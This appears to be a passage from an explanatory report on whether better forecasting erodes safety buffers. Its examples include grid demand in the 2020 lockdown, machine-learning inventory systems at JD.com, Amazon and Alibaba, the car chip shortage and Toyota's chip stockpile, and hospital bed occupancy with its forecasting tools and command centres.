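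Developers could also add simulated extremes to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly changed the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms for training. Sun and colleagues favour storms from physics-based models, because nobody had shown that generative AI could produce realistic extremes beyond its own training data. Simulated storms, like Elia's simulated plant failures, cover only the events that someone thought to include.

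### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown

Few forecasters had thought to include an event like the lockdowns of spring 2020 in their models. Models of electricity demand rely on calendar and weather data, which did not reflect the closure of offices and factories. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, report that the usual French models performed poorly from the start of the lockdown. They reduced the errors significantly by building models that adjust continuously to recent errors. They also used data from Italy, which had locked down about a week earlier, much as FourCastNet drew on storms in other oceans.

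An adaptive model can correct its errors only after making some. Suppose a lockdown cuts demand by 10% overnight, and the model removes a fifth of the remaining error each day. The forecast is 10% too high on the first day, about 5% on the fourth and 2% after a week. Over the 55 days of the French lockdown, the extra error would average 0.9%. A buffer sized to that average would cover less than a tenth of the first day's error.

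Until the model's forecasts become accurate again, the grid depends on buffers the operator already holds. A sudden drop in demand requires downward reserve and the kind of voltage control that Spain lacked in 2025.

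## Lean inventories, car makers' chips and the pandemic

The lockdowns of 2020 upset forecasts of electricity demand and also stopped deliveries to shops and factories. Manufacturers can hold spare stock as a buffer, but many had spent decades shrinking theirs through just-in-time supply, in which a factory orders small quantities often so that parts arrive shortly before workers need them. Toyota developed the method in Japan. In surveys from 2007 and 2015, about 70% of manufacturers said they used lean production, the broader approach that includes just-in-time supply (Ortiz 2023, *Spread Too Thin*).

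Low stocks don't prove that a company forecasts well. Part of its inventory is cycle stock, which is used up between deliveries and averages half an order. The rest is mostly safety stock, the only part to which the rule z × σ × √L applies. A company can reduce safety stock by shortening the lead time L as well as by reducing the forecast error σ.

Suppose a factory uses 100 parts a week, its weekly forecast error has a standard deviation of 20, and it wants 99% coverage while it waits for each order:

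| | Order size | Lead time | σ | Cycle stock | Safety stock | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly orders | 400 | 4 weeks | 20 | 200 | 93 | 293 |
| Same, with a better forecast | 400 | 4 weeks | 14 | 200 | 65 | 265 |
| Just-in-time, same forecast | 100 | 1 week | 20 | 50 | 47 | 97 |

The better forecast cuts the average stock by about 10%, and just-in-time supply cuts it by two thirds. If deliveries stopped, the average stock would last nearly three weeks with the better forecast and about one week with just-in-time supply. Inventories can therefore become thin enough to matter in a crisis even if forecasting doesn't improve.

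### Machine learning in retailers' warehouses

JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, used to forecast demand and delivery times with machine learning, then calculate its orders from the forecasts. Qi, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, replaced both steps with one neural network. They used past data to work out which orders would have cost least if JD.com had known the future, then trained the network to produce similar orders from the information available at the time.

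With this design, a manager can no longer look up safety stock as a separate figure. The network produces a single order quantity that includes any buffer, and the size of that buffer depends on the costs the developers choose for training. Qi and colleagues set the cost of a missing unit at 88 and the cost of a leftover unit at 12, which gives a coverage target of 88% under the baker's formula.

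They tested the network from 30 March to 30 April 2020 on 1,052 products, mostly teaware and ingredients for baking and cooking. JD.com's marketing and retail staff had volunteered the products, so the researchers compared them with others that had similar demand and delivery times. The network's products had enough stock for 18.6 days of demand on average, compared with 20.4 days for the others, and were out of stock on 17% of days, compared with 26%. A month earlier, both groups had held about 16.4 days of stock. Days of stock rose in both groups as China reopened, and the network limited the increase.

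Amazon ran a longer trial with a stronger design, reported in *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022). It randomly assigned 10,000 products either to the existing ordering system or to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries decisions in a simulation and adjusts them to earn a higher reward. Over 26 weeks, the new policy reduced inventory by about 12%, give or take six percentage points, with no statistically significant change in revenue.

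The simulation replayed past demand but assumed that suppliers always delivered in full. Madeka and colleagues warn that this could distort the comparison between policies. If suppliers sometimes deliver only part of an order, a policy that always buys more may do better because it has extra stock when deliveries fall short. In a simulation without shortfalls, the extra stock only adds cost, and training tends to remove it. Madeka and colleagues suggest constantly checking the simulation against reality. That would work for the partial deliveries a retailer sees every month, but not for a supplier failure that has never happened.

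Alibaba has gone furthest in using such a system. By October 2025, one reinforcement-learning model was deciding orders for all the products that the company manages itself on Tmall, its online marketplace, as Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe in *DeepStock*. That amounts to more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The model follows a simple rule:

order = target − stock on hand or on its way (or zero, if the stock already exceeds the target)

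A neural network sets the target from recent sales, demand forecasts and other information about the product. During training, the developers valued a one-percentage-point cut in the share of days out of stock about as much as a two-day cut in inventory.

In April 2025, Alibaba extended the model to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. Xie and colleagues compared the results with a simulation of what the old systems would have ordered that month. Stock fell by one day of sales for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in how often products ran out. The best-selling domestic products had the largest reduction, about four days. An earlier pilot had cut stock by 9.5 days, but Alibaba had picked the products for that pilot because their inventory was in poor shape.

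JD.com is testing a newer model on a much smaller scale. According to *ORPR* (2025), the company ran a 30-day field trial in September 2025 and was using the model for 331 products by October, with lower costs and less stock.

So machine learning can clearly reduce inventories without causing more ordinary shortages, but it is less clear that better forecasts cause the reduction. The trials changed the whole method of ordering, and JD.com's old system already used machine-learning forecasts, so much of the reduction may have come from turning the same information into better orders. The consumer-goods manufacturer studied by Fernández-Palacios and colleagues remains the clearest example of a company whose inventory falls because its forecast errors fall.

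These trials also provide little evidence about rare shocks. JD.com's took place during the pandemic, but it lasted a month and covered goods such as teacups and flour. Alibaba aims to retrain its model about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. That record is much shorter than Elia's two years, so rare disruptions will almost always be missing from it. Alibaba also trains the model as if each product's delivery time were fixed, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the model may order too little if delivery times vary widely.

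Still, the lost protection is small. If deliveries of a product stop for two months, a warehouse with two fewer days of stock loses at most two more days of sales, or about 3% of the sales in that period. Alibaba estimates that the model reduced its inventory by 350 million yuan, from about 5 billion, and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. Keeping the old buffer would cost that much each year, plus storage and spoilage. If Alibaba needed the buffer once in twenty years, it would have to prevent losses of 266 million yuan each time to cover the cost of capital alone. That is about three quarters of the value of the extra stock, which is probably more than a retailer would lose by running out of most consumer goods. Factories differ because one missing part can stop production of something worth thousands of times as much.

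### Did lean manufacturers suffer more?

Ortiz, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, searched news reports and company filings for terms such as "pull system" and "zero inventory" to identify manufacturers that had adopted just-in-time supply. Ortiz found about 185 listed US companies and the year each one switched, then compared them with other firms in a sample of about 2,500 manufacturers from 1971 to 2019.

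| | Just-in-time firms |
|---|---|
| Inventory relative to sales | 13% lower after the switch |
| Sales | 9% higher after the switch |
| Sales per worker | 7.5% higher after the switch |
| Volatility of sales growth | 17% lower than at other firms |
| Volatility of employment growth | 23% lower than at other firms |
| Sales when severe weather hit a supplier | fell 8.6% more than at other firms |
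| Employment when severe weather hit a supplier | fell 6.6% more than at other firms |

More productive firms may be more likely to adopt just-in-time supply, so Ortiz doesn't attribute the gains to it alone. The weather results come from a much smaller sample of 172 firms, and Ortiz located suppliers by their headquarters, which may be far from their factories. In a larger sample with weaker controls, the extra losses were only 2.5% for sales and 1.4% for employment, and could easily have been due to chance. The evidence from order backlogs is firmer. When backlogs grew relative to new orders across the economy, sales fell 30–50% more at just-in-time firms than at others.

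Ortiz then built a model economy in which firms choose whether to adopt just-in-time supply, and fitted one version to data from 1971–1989 and another to data from 1990–2019. In normal times, profits were 8.8% higher and welfare was 0.38% higher in the later, leaner economy. Ortiz also simulated a sudden rise in the cost of placing orders, large enough to reproduce the fall in US output at the start of the pandemic. Output fell more than twice as far in the leaner economy as in the earlier one.

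The size of that gap depends heavily on how the model is set up. Ortiz (2022), an earlier version of the paper, compared the lean economy with one that had no just-in-time firms. The lean economy's output still fell further, but only by about 15%, and the gain in firm value in normal times was just 1.3%. The two versions agree on the direction of the effect, but neither gives a dependable estimate of its size.

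The later figures help explain why firms stay lean. Over nine normal years, an extra 8.8% profit a year adds up to about 79% of one year's profit. A firm that suffers a disruption in the tenth year still comes out ahead unless it loses more than that because of its low stocks.

None of these results involves forecasting. Firms in the model hold less stock because frequent orders have become cheaper. Ortiz's work therefore supports the idea that smaller buffers can make a shock worse, but it is not evidence that better forecasts shrank the buffers.

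### French firms and the first Chinese lockdown

The effect of inventories during the pandemic is hard to isolate because lockdowns soon disrupted supply and demand almost everywhere. *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains* (Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean, 2022) avoids this problem by studying the first few weeks. China locked down in late January 2020, about six weeks before France's other main trading partners, so French firms with Chinese suppliers briefly faced a shortage that other French importers largely avoided.

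The sample was about 30,000 firms that both imported parts or materials and exported goods. About 45% of them had bought from China in the months before the lockdown. From February to June, this group's imports fell 7.4%, its exports 5% and its domestic sales 5.5%, all relative to the other firms. The gap was widest in April, at about 15% for exports and 12% for domestic sales, and had closed by June.

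Lafrogne-Joussier and colleagues then separated the firms by their inventory in 2018. They classed a firm's inventory as high if it was in the top fifth for its industry, measured in days of sales. Firms with high inventory lost as much of their imports as others that bought from China, but their exports did not fall significantly relative to those of firms without Chinese suppliers. The average loss of exports came entirely from the firms with less inventory.

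The difference in exports between the two groups was about 5.3%, with a standard error of 2.7%, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 11%. The evidence was weaker when high inventory meant more than 45 days of sales. Company accounts also don't separate parts from finished goods, so it is unclear whether firms kept exporting because their factories had parts or because they had finished products in stock.

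Having suppliers in several countries helped less than expected. Firms that already bought the same goods from China and elsewhere did no better on average than those that bought only from China, partly because many of the latter quickly found new suppliers. *The effects of the shortage of Chinese inputs on French firms* (2024), a later summary by the same researchers, reports an exception for standardised goods, because replacements from another country were easier to use.

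The shortage that distinguished these firms lasted only a month or two, and stocks ran down as the crisis went on. Lafrogne-Joussier and colleagues note that French manufacturers' inventories were historically low in 2021, after 18 months of the pandemic, and conclude that such buffers are not enough in the long run.

### When extra stock did not help

By contrast, Swink, Kovach and Roh found no evidence that extra inventory made manufacturers more resilient during the pandemic, even in industries where demand rose. They compared firms' profits and recovery times. Firms that used supply chain planning software lost less money and recovered faster.

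They worked with a leading provider of such software, which had an interest in the result. They matched the users with similar firms, but users may still have been better managed in ways the data didn't capture. Even so, there are good reasons why inventory might help in the French study and not in this one. Stock helps when deliveries fail but becomes a cost when sales collapse, and in 2020 many firms faced both problems within a few months. The French researchers studied a short interruption of supply, the kind of shock that inventory absorbs best.

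A surge in demand can also exhaust a stock quickly. *Short-term, agile planning proved to be best approach during pandemic* (VCU News) describes a packaged-food company whose restaurant sales disappeared in March 2020 while demand for its other products rose by almost a third within a couple of weeks. If the company had held an extra two weeks' worth of normal sales in its warehouse and kept producing at its usual rate, a one-third rise in demand would have used up the extra stock in six weeks.

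In response, the company shortened its forecasts to one week, from one month for finished goods and four months for ingredients. At the same time, it planned production weekly instead of monthly, ran its factories on Saturdays, and cut its range from 158 products to 15. Researchers who had been working with the company built a simulation of its supply chain to see which measures mattered. In the simulation, shorter forecasts and weekly planning were the most effective combination, and the company could have managed without the extra shifts or the smaller range. The managers doubted that last finding because their planners were already overstretched and might have made mistakes with the full range.

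Forecasting can also protect a company in this way. During the lockdown, forecasting a week ahead from current orders was more useful than forecasting months ahead from old sales patterns, much as adaptive models were more useful for predicting French electricity demand. But the company could use the new forecasts only because its factories had the capacity to make more of what people wanted.

### What the national inventory ratio can and cannot show

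If better forecasting had shrunk buffers across an economy, the ratio of inventories to sales might have fallen. In the United States, this ratio has fallen by about 20% since 1970, and Ortiz attributes part of the decline to lean inventory management.

The US Census Bureau's monthly figures, which measure the ratio differently, show that businesses held stocks worth about 1.5 months of sales in the early 1990s and about 1.3 months by the mid-2000s. The ratio jumped to nearly 1.5 during the financial crisis, fell back, and had risen to around 1.4 by 2016. It exceeded 1.6 in April 2020 but was only about 1.25 by mid-2021. It recovered to nearly 1.4 in 2023 and was slightly below that in 2025. Businesses rebuilt their stocks after the pandemic, but only to roughly the level of 2019.

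Most of the long decline came before the retailers' trials, and the ratio has shown no clear downward trend since. AI could still have had an effect too small to see in the ratio. If companies with a tenth of all US inventories adopted a system like Amazon's and cut their stocks by 12%, the national ratio would fall by 1.2%, or less than 0.02 months of sales, which is far smaller than its usual swings.

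The ratio also mixes safety stock with cycle stock and unwanted goods. It rose in April 2020 because sales had collapsed, even though many shops had empty shelves. A high ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the economy is well prepared for a shock.

Businesses also change their stocks for reasons that have little to do with forecasting. Longer delivery times call for more safety stock, and higher interest rates make it more expensive. A threat to supply can even lead firms to hold less stock. *An Examination of the Tariff-Induced "Tug of War"* (Paraskevas, Wiedmer and Craighead, 2025) found that US firms in industries affected by the 2018 tariffs became leaner than firms in other industries. After the pandemic, 46% of the supply chain leaders surveyed in McKinsey's *Supply chain inventory inertia* expected to reduce or drop their risk buffers, and only 7% planned to add inventory.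 A later fall in the ratio could reflect fading memories of the shortages as easily as better forecasts.

### How car makers lost their place in the queue

The shortage of computer chips for cars began with a forecast. When car factories closed in the spring of 2020, most manufacturers expected demand for cars to stay weak for the rest of the year and cut their chip orders. Chipmakers gave the freed capacity to companies that made computers, phones and game consoles, which people working and studying at home were buying in large numbers.

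Car sales recovered much sooner than expected. When car makers tried to restore their orders in the second half of 2020, other customers were ahead of them in line. A chip takes months to make even when a factory has room, and cars mostly use older types that chipmakers had little reason to build new capacity for. By early 2021, car makers around the world were stopping assembly lines. The February blackouts in Texas then shut several chip plants in Austin, and a fire in March damaged an important plant in Japan.

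Ordinary stocks were far too small, as a simple example shows. Suppose a car maker that normally needs 100 chips a week has cut its orders to 60. If demand returns to normal and new orders take 20 weeks to arrive, the company will be short of 40 chips a week, or 800 in total.

| Stock at the start | Runs out after | Chips missing, 20-week wait | Chips missing, 40-week wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks of normal use (200) | 5 weeks | 600 | 1,400 |
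| 10 weeks of normal use (1,000) | 25 weeks | 0 | 600 |

The last column covers a company that has lost its place in the queue and has to wait twice as long. The standard rule for safety stock uses past lead times, but chip lead times lengthened just when car makers needed chips most, because so many customers were ordering at once. A company could have estimated its own forecast errors perfectly and still held far too little stock.

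The chip shortage fails the first test for erosion, since the car makers' demand forecasts were badly wrong and there is no sign that they had been improving. The companies cut their chip orders because they expected to sell fewer cars, not because their forecast errors had shrunk, and just-in-time supply had already left them with small stocks. But the forecast made the shortage worse. A company that cancels chip orders because it predicts weak demand loses more than those chips if it can't regain its place in the queue.

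### Toyota's stock of chips

Toyota was better prepared because of the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, which cut off some of its parts for months. The company concluded that chips took too long to replace and asked its suppliers to hold a two- to six-month supply, depending on how long a new order would take.

That was a much larger stock than was usual in Japanese industry. *The propagation of economic impacts through supply chains* uses a model calibrated to the same earthquake, in which firms aim to keep enough inputs for nine days of production on average, and even two months of chips is almost seven times as much.

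Toyota stockpiled the parts that would be hardest to replace and kept just-in-time supply for the others. It based the size of the stock on the time needed to restore supply, not on past forecast errors, so a better sales forecast would not have reduced it. Suppliers held most of the chips, so an analyst who looked only at Toyota's own inventory would have missed much of this buffer. The same problem could affect Ortiz's data and the French study.

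Such a stock is cheap compared with the cars that can't be built without it. Suppose each car contains $500 worth of chips, the company keeps four months' supply, and capital costs 5% a year. The stock costs about $8 for every car produced, plus storage and the risk that some chips become obsolete. If the company loses $2,000 in profit on each car it can't build, the stock pays for itself by saving about two weeks of production once every ten years.

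In early 2021, Ford, General Motors, Volkswagen and others closed factories for weeks at a time, while Toyota kept most of its production going. Toyota sold more cars than General Motors in the United States that year, which no company had done since 1931. Its supply of chips was probably not the only reason, since Toyota also had popular cars and close relationships with its suppliers, but it gave Toyota several months in which competitors had less to sell.

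In August 2021, Toyota announced that it would cut its worldwide production for September by about 40%, or 360,000 vehicles. How long a stock lasts depends on how much of the normal supply is missing:

time until the stock runs out = months of stock ÷ share of deliveries missing

A four-month stock lasts four months if deliveries stop, eight if they fall by half and sixteen if they fall by a quarter. Toyota had been drawing on its stocks for roughly eight months by September. Those stocks varied by chip, so the scarcest could have run out earlier while others remained plentiful.

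By then, chips were only part of the problem. Outbreaks of Covid-19 in Southeast Asia had closed factories that made other components, and Toyota couldn't finish a car without those parts, however many chips it had. Spain's large power reserve was similarly of little use against high voltage in 2025.

Toyota had planned to build 9.3 million vehicles in the year to March 2022. It lowered the target to 9 million in September 2021 and to 8.5 million in February 2022, a total reduction of almost 9%. Its stock of chips therefore postponed the losses and probably reduced them, but could not outlast a worldwide shortage lasting more than a year.

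Toyota had built up its stock of chips in the years when they were easy to get. Other car makers could not copy it once the shortage had begun. To increase its stock from one month's supply to four within a year, a company has to order 25% more chips than it uses that year. If every car maker had tried this in 2021, the wait for chips would have become even longer.

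## Hospital beds, staff and protective equipment

A hospital's main buffer is empty beds with enough staff to look after whoever arrives. It can't save an unused nursing shift for a busier night the way Toyota could store chips for months. Occupancy is the share of staffed beds in use, so 85% occupancy leaves 15% of them free as a buffer.

### Why waits climb as a hospital fills

Patients arrive at irregular intervals and stay for different lengths of time, so the number who need a bed changes from day to day. A nearly full ward has little room for a busy spell. It also takes a long time to work through the resulting queue, because new patients claim most of the beds that come free. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait for a ward with c beds, occupancy ρ and average stay s:

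average wait = P(wait) × s ÷ (c × (1 − ρ))

P(wait) is the probability that a new patient finds every bed taken. As occupancy approaches 100%, P(wait) rises towards 1 and 1 − ρ shrinks towards zero, so the wait grows without limit. For a 50-bed ward where patients arrive at random and stay five days on average, the standard queueing model gives these figures:

| Average occupancy | Patients who have to wait | Average wait, all patients |
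|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9% | 1 hour |
| 85% | 19% | 3 hours |
| 90% | 36% | 9 hours |
| 95% | 63% | 30 hours |
| 98% | 84% | 4 days |

If the ward sends patients elsewhere instead of making them wait, the share it refuses also rises with demand. It would refuse about 2% of patients if demand were enough to fill 40 of its 50 beds, and about 9% if demand were enough to fill 49.

Real hospitals show the same pattern, but less neatly. NHS Improvement, which then oversaw English hospitals, found in 2017 that performance on emergency waiting times dropped by 3% at the average hospital trust when occupancy rose from below 88% to 88–92%. The drop reached 8% at full occupancy, according to HSJ, a magazine for health managers. Some trusts coped well even when nearly full, for example by having more senior staff. *Hospital Occupancy and Emergency Department Boarding During the COVID-19 Pandemic* covers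 US hospitals in 2020 and 2021. In 89% of the monthly records with occupancy above 85%, emergency department patients waited longer than the four-hour standard for a ward bed.

Many managers treat 85% bed occupancy as the safe limit. The figure comes from *Dynamics of bed use in accommodating emergency admissions* (Bagust and colleagues, 1999), which simulated emergency admissions to a hypothetical English hospital with a pool of 200 beds. The risk of having no bed for an emergency patient became noticeable when average occupancy exceeded about 85%. At 90% or more, the hospital could expect regular shortages and occasional crises.

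A medical college in Australasia cited the simulation when claiming that systems of all kinds run most efficiently at 85% occupancy, although the simulation did not measure harm to patients or look for the most efficient occupancy. Bain, Taylor and colleagues (2010), in *Myths of ideal hospital occupancy*, replied that queueing theory supports no such general figure. The safe level depends on how patients arrive, how long they stay and how many beds there are. The best number of beds also depends on the cost of turning a patient away compared with the cost of an empty bed, the same trade-off the baker makes with bagels.

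Pratt and Wood (2021), in *Addressing overestimation and insensitivity in the 85% target for average bed occupancy*, simulated wards of different sizes using England-wide data on patients' stays. Suitable average occupancy ranged from 45% to 79% for a 15-bed ward and from 64% to 84% for a 50-bed ward. Small wards need proportionally more spare beds because their patient numbers vary more relative to the average. If a ward has 10 patients on average and their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random counts, it needs 18 beds to have enough on 99% of days, which makes its average occupancy 56%.

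Hospitals need fewer spare beds for patients whose arrival they can predict. A Swedish guideline, cited in *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices* (2026), sets target occupancy at 85% for unplanned care and 95% for planned care. A good forecast could make some emergency demand more predictable, like planned care, so that it too needs fewer spare beds.

### A forecast and nine beds

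Suppose a hospital has 180 patients on average, and the number varies according to a Poisson distribution. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √180, or about 13.4. To have enough beds 99% of the time, the hospital needs 180 + 2.33 × 13.4, or about 211 beds.

If a forecast explains half of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is about 9.5, and the same rule gives 202 beds. If an unexpected surge then adds 25 patients, the average rises to 205, which fits in the first hospital but not in the one with 202 beds. The last column assumes that the day-to-day variation stays the same during the surge.

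| Hospital | Beds | Normal occupancy | Enough beds, normal day | Enough beds, surge day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 211 | 85% | 99% | 67% |
| Forecast, fewer beds | 202 | 89% | 99% | 38% |
| Forecast, same beds | 211 | 85% | over 99.9% | 74% |

The calculation for 202 beds assumes that the hospital can act on its forecasts by postponing operations on busy days and bringing others forward to quiet ones. If it can't, the number of patients varies as much as it would without a forecast, and 202 beds are too few on about 5% of days instead of 1%.

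Planners also fix the number of physical beds years ahead, so a forecast for tomorrow or next week helps little with that decision. Such a forecast can change how many nurses work on a given day and how many planned operations go ahead. *Machine learning based forecast for the prediction of inpatient bed demand* describes these choices at Geisinger Medical Center in Pennsylvania, which has about 350 adult beds and is often more than 90% full. When staff expect too many patients, they can move operations to nearby hospitals, rearrange the surgical schedule, speed up discharges and adjust staffing.

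Planned operations therefore serve as a buffer too, though a slow one. Suppose 25 beds hold patients recovering from planned surgery and a third of them go home each day. Cancelling all new planned operations would free about 8 beds on the first day and 18 within three days. That helps in an epidemic that builds over weeks, but much less after a train crash.

### Forecasting tools in use

University College London Hospitals (UCLH) has one of the best-documented forecasting tools. King, Farrington and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*, describe how it produces a forecast four times a day:

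1. Machine-learning models estimate each emergency patient's probability of admission from information such as age, test results and location in the department. There are 12 models, each for patients who have been there for a different length of time.
2. The tool combines these probabilities with typical waiting times to estimate how many of the patients will need a bed in the next four or eight hours.
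3. It separately estimates how many people will arrive and need a bed within that time.
4. It combines the two distributions by convolution, as Elia does for forecast errors and plant failures, and emails the result to the bed planners.

King and colleagues compared the tool's afternoon forecasts with a six-week average of past admissions, the kind of simple estimate most hospitals use. They repeated the comparison with models trained and tested on pandemic data.

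| | Before the pandemic | During the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, tool | 4.0 admissions (17%) | 4.2 admissions (30%) |
| Average error, six-week average | 6.5 admissions (32%) | 4.9 admissions (33%) |

The tool's advantage fell from 38% to 14%. King and colleagues also had to limit one step to the latest six weeks of waiting-time data. The forecast remained useful in abnormal conditions, but its earlier accuracy was a poor guide to its performance in them.

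If UCLH applied the standard rule to its pre-pandemic errors, with a 99% target and a normal curve, its evening buffer would fall from about 19 beds to 12. King and colleagues do not report such a reduction, or any measured effect on beds, staffing or cancelled operations. They wrote that the benefits were "hard to isolate" from other changes at the hospital. UCLH (2024) later said the project aimed to help staff have enough beds in the right wards.

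A national NHS tool in England forecasts emergency admissions further ahead, up to three weeks, using past admissions, weather and public holidays. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* reports that it is about twice as accurate as a baseline model. Managers can prepare for surges and reallocate resources to planned care when they expect emergency demand to be low. Users can also compare recent forecasts with actual admissions, according to NHS England's *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025), so they can notice when the tool starts to fail.

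In December 2025, the tool had 170 active users a month across 50 NHS organisations, an average of between three and four in each. The UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks* mentions positive feedback from staff but no measured change in waits, staffing or cancellations. With so few users, any effect on the number of beds in England is probably small.

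In *Development of a machine learning model*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) used records of 38,656 operations to develop a model that predicts how many patients will need intensive care after planned surgery. Surgeons schedule these patients in advance, so a hospital could spread them across the week. But the test used past records, so it can't show whether a hospital using the model would need fewer beds or cancel fewer operations.

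### Fuller hospitals with command centres

Some hospitals go further and put forecasts, live data and the staff who assign beds in one command centre. Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore opened one in 2016. According to *Use of Systems Engineering to Design a Hospital Command Center* (2019), occupancy then rose from 85% to 92% while delays for patients fell. An administrator told Roth that the hospital had in effect gained 16 beds without opening any (*4 Insights to Build a Better Command Center*, 2018).

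The hospital could fill more of its beds without longer delays because its staff used them more efficiently. But the share of empty beds fell by almost half. A hospital has room for about 18% more patients at 85% occupancy, but only about 9% more at 92%.

The University of Michigan's health system reports an even larger gain. Gavin (2025), in *America doesn't have enough hospital beds. This could help*, describes a command centre that uses data dashboards and an AI tool for placing patients. Two years after it opened, adults spent 33% less time waiting for beds and their average stay was 8% shorter. The hospitals accepted 80% of requests to transfer patients from elsewhere, up from 70%. These and other changes had the same effect as opening 63 beds. One of the doctors in charge said the new procedures "let us use every last bed all the time".

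Shorter stays also help in a surge, since each bed can serve more patients. The benefit depends on why the stays are shorter. A hospital can send recovered patients home sooner during an epidemic, but it can't speed up the recovery of those who are still seriously ill.

Other command centres save beds by pooling them. *How Hospital Command Centers Streamline Patient Flow* (American Hospital Association, 2026) describes Sutter Health, a California system with 27 hospitals, which opened a centre in 2025 to balance patients between overcrowded hospitals and those with empty beds. Two separate hospitals with 90 patients each would need about 224 beds between them to reach the 99% target, compared with 211 if they could share every bed. Pooling can therefore reduce the calculated buffer even if forecasts stay the same.

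The evidence that command centres work is weak. *Feasibility and Clinical Value of Hospital Capacity Command Centres*, a review by the Montreal hospital group MUHC, identified 16 centres and found shorter stays and waits, but the studies were before-and-after comparisons without control groups. Bagust and colleagues had warned that such year-on-year comparisons at a single hospital are futile because random variation obscures any effect.

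*Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) compared a hospital in Bradford, England, with nearby control hospitals that had no command centre. Deaths fell in Bradford, but by at least as much at the other hospitals. Readmissions improved only in Bradford. The software alone had no significant effect on patient safety, and related work by the same team found no improvement in patient flow. The centre started running shortly before the pandemic, so its effect is especially hard to separate from other changes.

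### Has a forecast led any hospital to cut beds?

None of these hospitals reports closing beds because its forecasts improved. Michigan opened a new building that will have 264 beds. In October 2026, England's Department of Health and Social Care announced 14 more urgent care schemes and 25 additional sites opening for the winter (*£140 million boost to urgent care to ease winter pressures on NHS*, 2026).

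However, a hospital can lose its buffer without closing a bed if it fills the beds it used to keep free. *A forecasting tool for a hospital to plan inbound transfers* describes how London Health Sciences Centre in Ontario forecast its Covid patients a week ahead to decide how many it could accept from other regions. When the forecast left beds to spare, the hospital expanded planned care. Some patients benefited from earlier treatment, and the hospital could stop planned admissions again if the forecast worsened, but in the meantime it had less room for anything the forecast missed.

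Johns Hopkins is the closest example of an eroded buffer, but it only partly meets the three tests. Its command centre introduced predictive tools, although the published results don't show how accurate they were. The buffer of empty beds then shrank as occupancy rose, but better teamwork and faster bed assignment may explain most of that. There is no evidence that the higher occupancy made a later shock more harmful.

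### Fewer beds before the new forecasts

Hospitals were losing beds long before AI forecasting tools existed. In England, the National Beds Inquiry of 2000 attributed the decline mainly to shorter stays, more day surgery and higher occupancy, according to a minister's answer in Parliament that year (Hansard, 2000). Average occupancy was then about 84%. The Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, also links later changes in bed numbers to shorter stays and day surgery.

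Better treatment can reduce the number of beds a hospital needs without reducing its buffer, but in England the buffer shrank too. According to *A compartmental model to describe acute medical in-patient flow through a hospital*, autumn occupancy rose from 87.7% in 2010 to 92% in 2019, so the share of free beds fell by about a third. The King's Fund, a health think tank, reports that occupancy regularly exceeded 95% in the winter of 2019–20, after a decade of tight funding. NHS England began developing its forecasting tool only in April 2021, so it can't have caused this earlier decline.

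American hospitals had more room before the pandemic but have lost much of it since. Leuchter, Delarmente and colleagues (2025), in *Health Care Staffing Shortages and Potential National Hospital Bed Shortage*, compared the years before the pandemic with the year after the public health emergency ended in May 2023:

| US hospitals | 2009–2019 | May 2023–April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Staffed beds | 802,000 | 674,000 |
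| Patients on an average day | 512,000 | 508,000 |
| Free staffed beds | 290,000 | 167,000 |
| Occupancy | 63.9% | 75.3% |

The number of patients hardly changed, but the number of free beds fell by 42%. The data for the two periods come from different surveys, so some of the drop may reflect differences in how hospitals counted their beds. Leuchter and colleagues suggest staff shortages and hospital closures as possible causes for future research to examine, but don't mention better forecasting.

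Occupancy also varied widely around the national average, from 43% in Wyoming to 88% in Rhode Island, and empty beds in Wyoming are of little use to a patient in Rhode Island. If neither bed numbers nor hospitalisation rates change, Leuchter and colleagues expect the ageing population to push occupancy of adult beds to 85% by about 2032. A hospital that improves its forecasts during those years could easily become fuller for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

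### Intensive care in 2020 and 2021

Most hospitals had spare beds during the first wave of Covid. In the US boarding study, median occupancy fell from 69.6% in January 2020 to 48.7% in April, as hospitals postponed operations and fewer people came to emergency departments. The shortage was in intensive care, which needs ventilators and specially trained staff. In 2018, the United States had 788,032 hospital beds but only 68,280 for adult intensive care, according to *Evaluation of the Anticipated Burden of COVID-19 on Hospital-Based Healthcare Services*.

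England's hospitals also had plenty of one kind of buffer and too little of another, as Spain did with its power reserve in 2025. *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England* measures occupancy in spring 2020 against surge capacity, which includes the extra beds hospitals had set up. No trust filled all its general beds, but 23 filled every bed suitable for a ventilator.

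Staffing was often the tightest limit on hospital capacity. *Hospital capacities and shortages of healthcare resources among US hospitals* found that 29% of the hospitals that reported on staffing between April and July 2020 had an immediate shortage, most often of nurses, while Covid patients typically occupied about 3% of their beds. Occupancy doesn't always reveal this kind of strain. In the boarding study, the median wait for a ward bed rose from 2.0 hours in January 2020 to 3.4 hours in December 2021, even though hospitals were slightly less full. More hospitals reported data by then, which may explain part of the difference.

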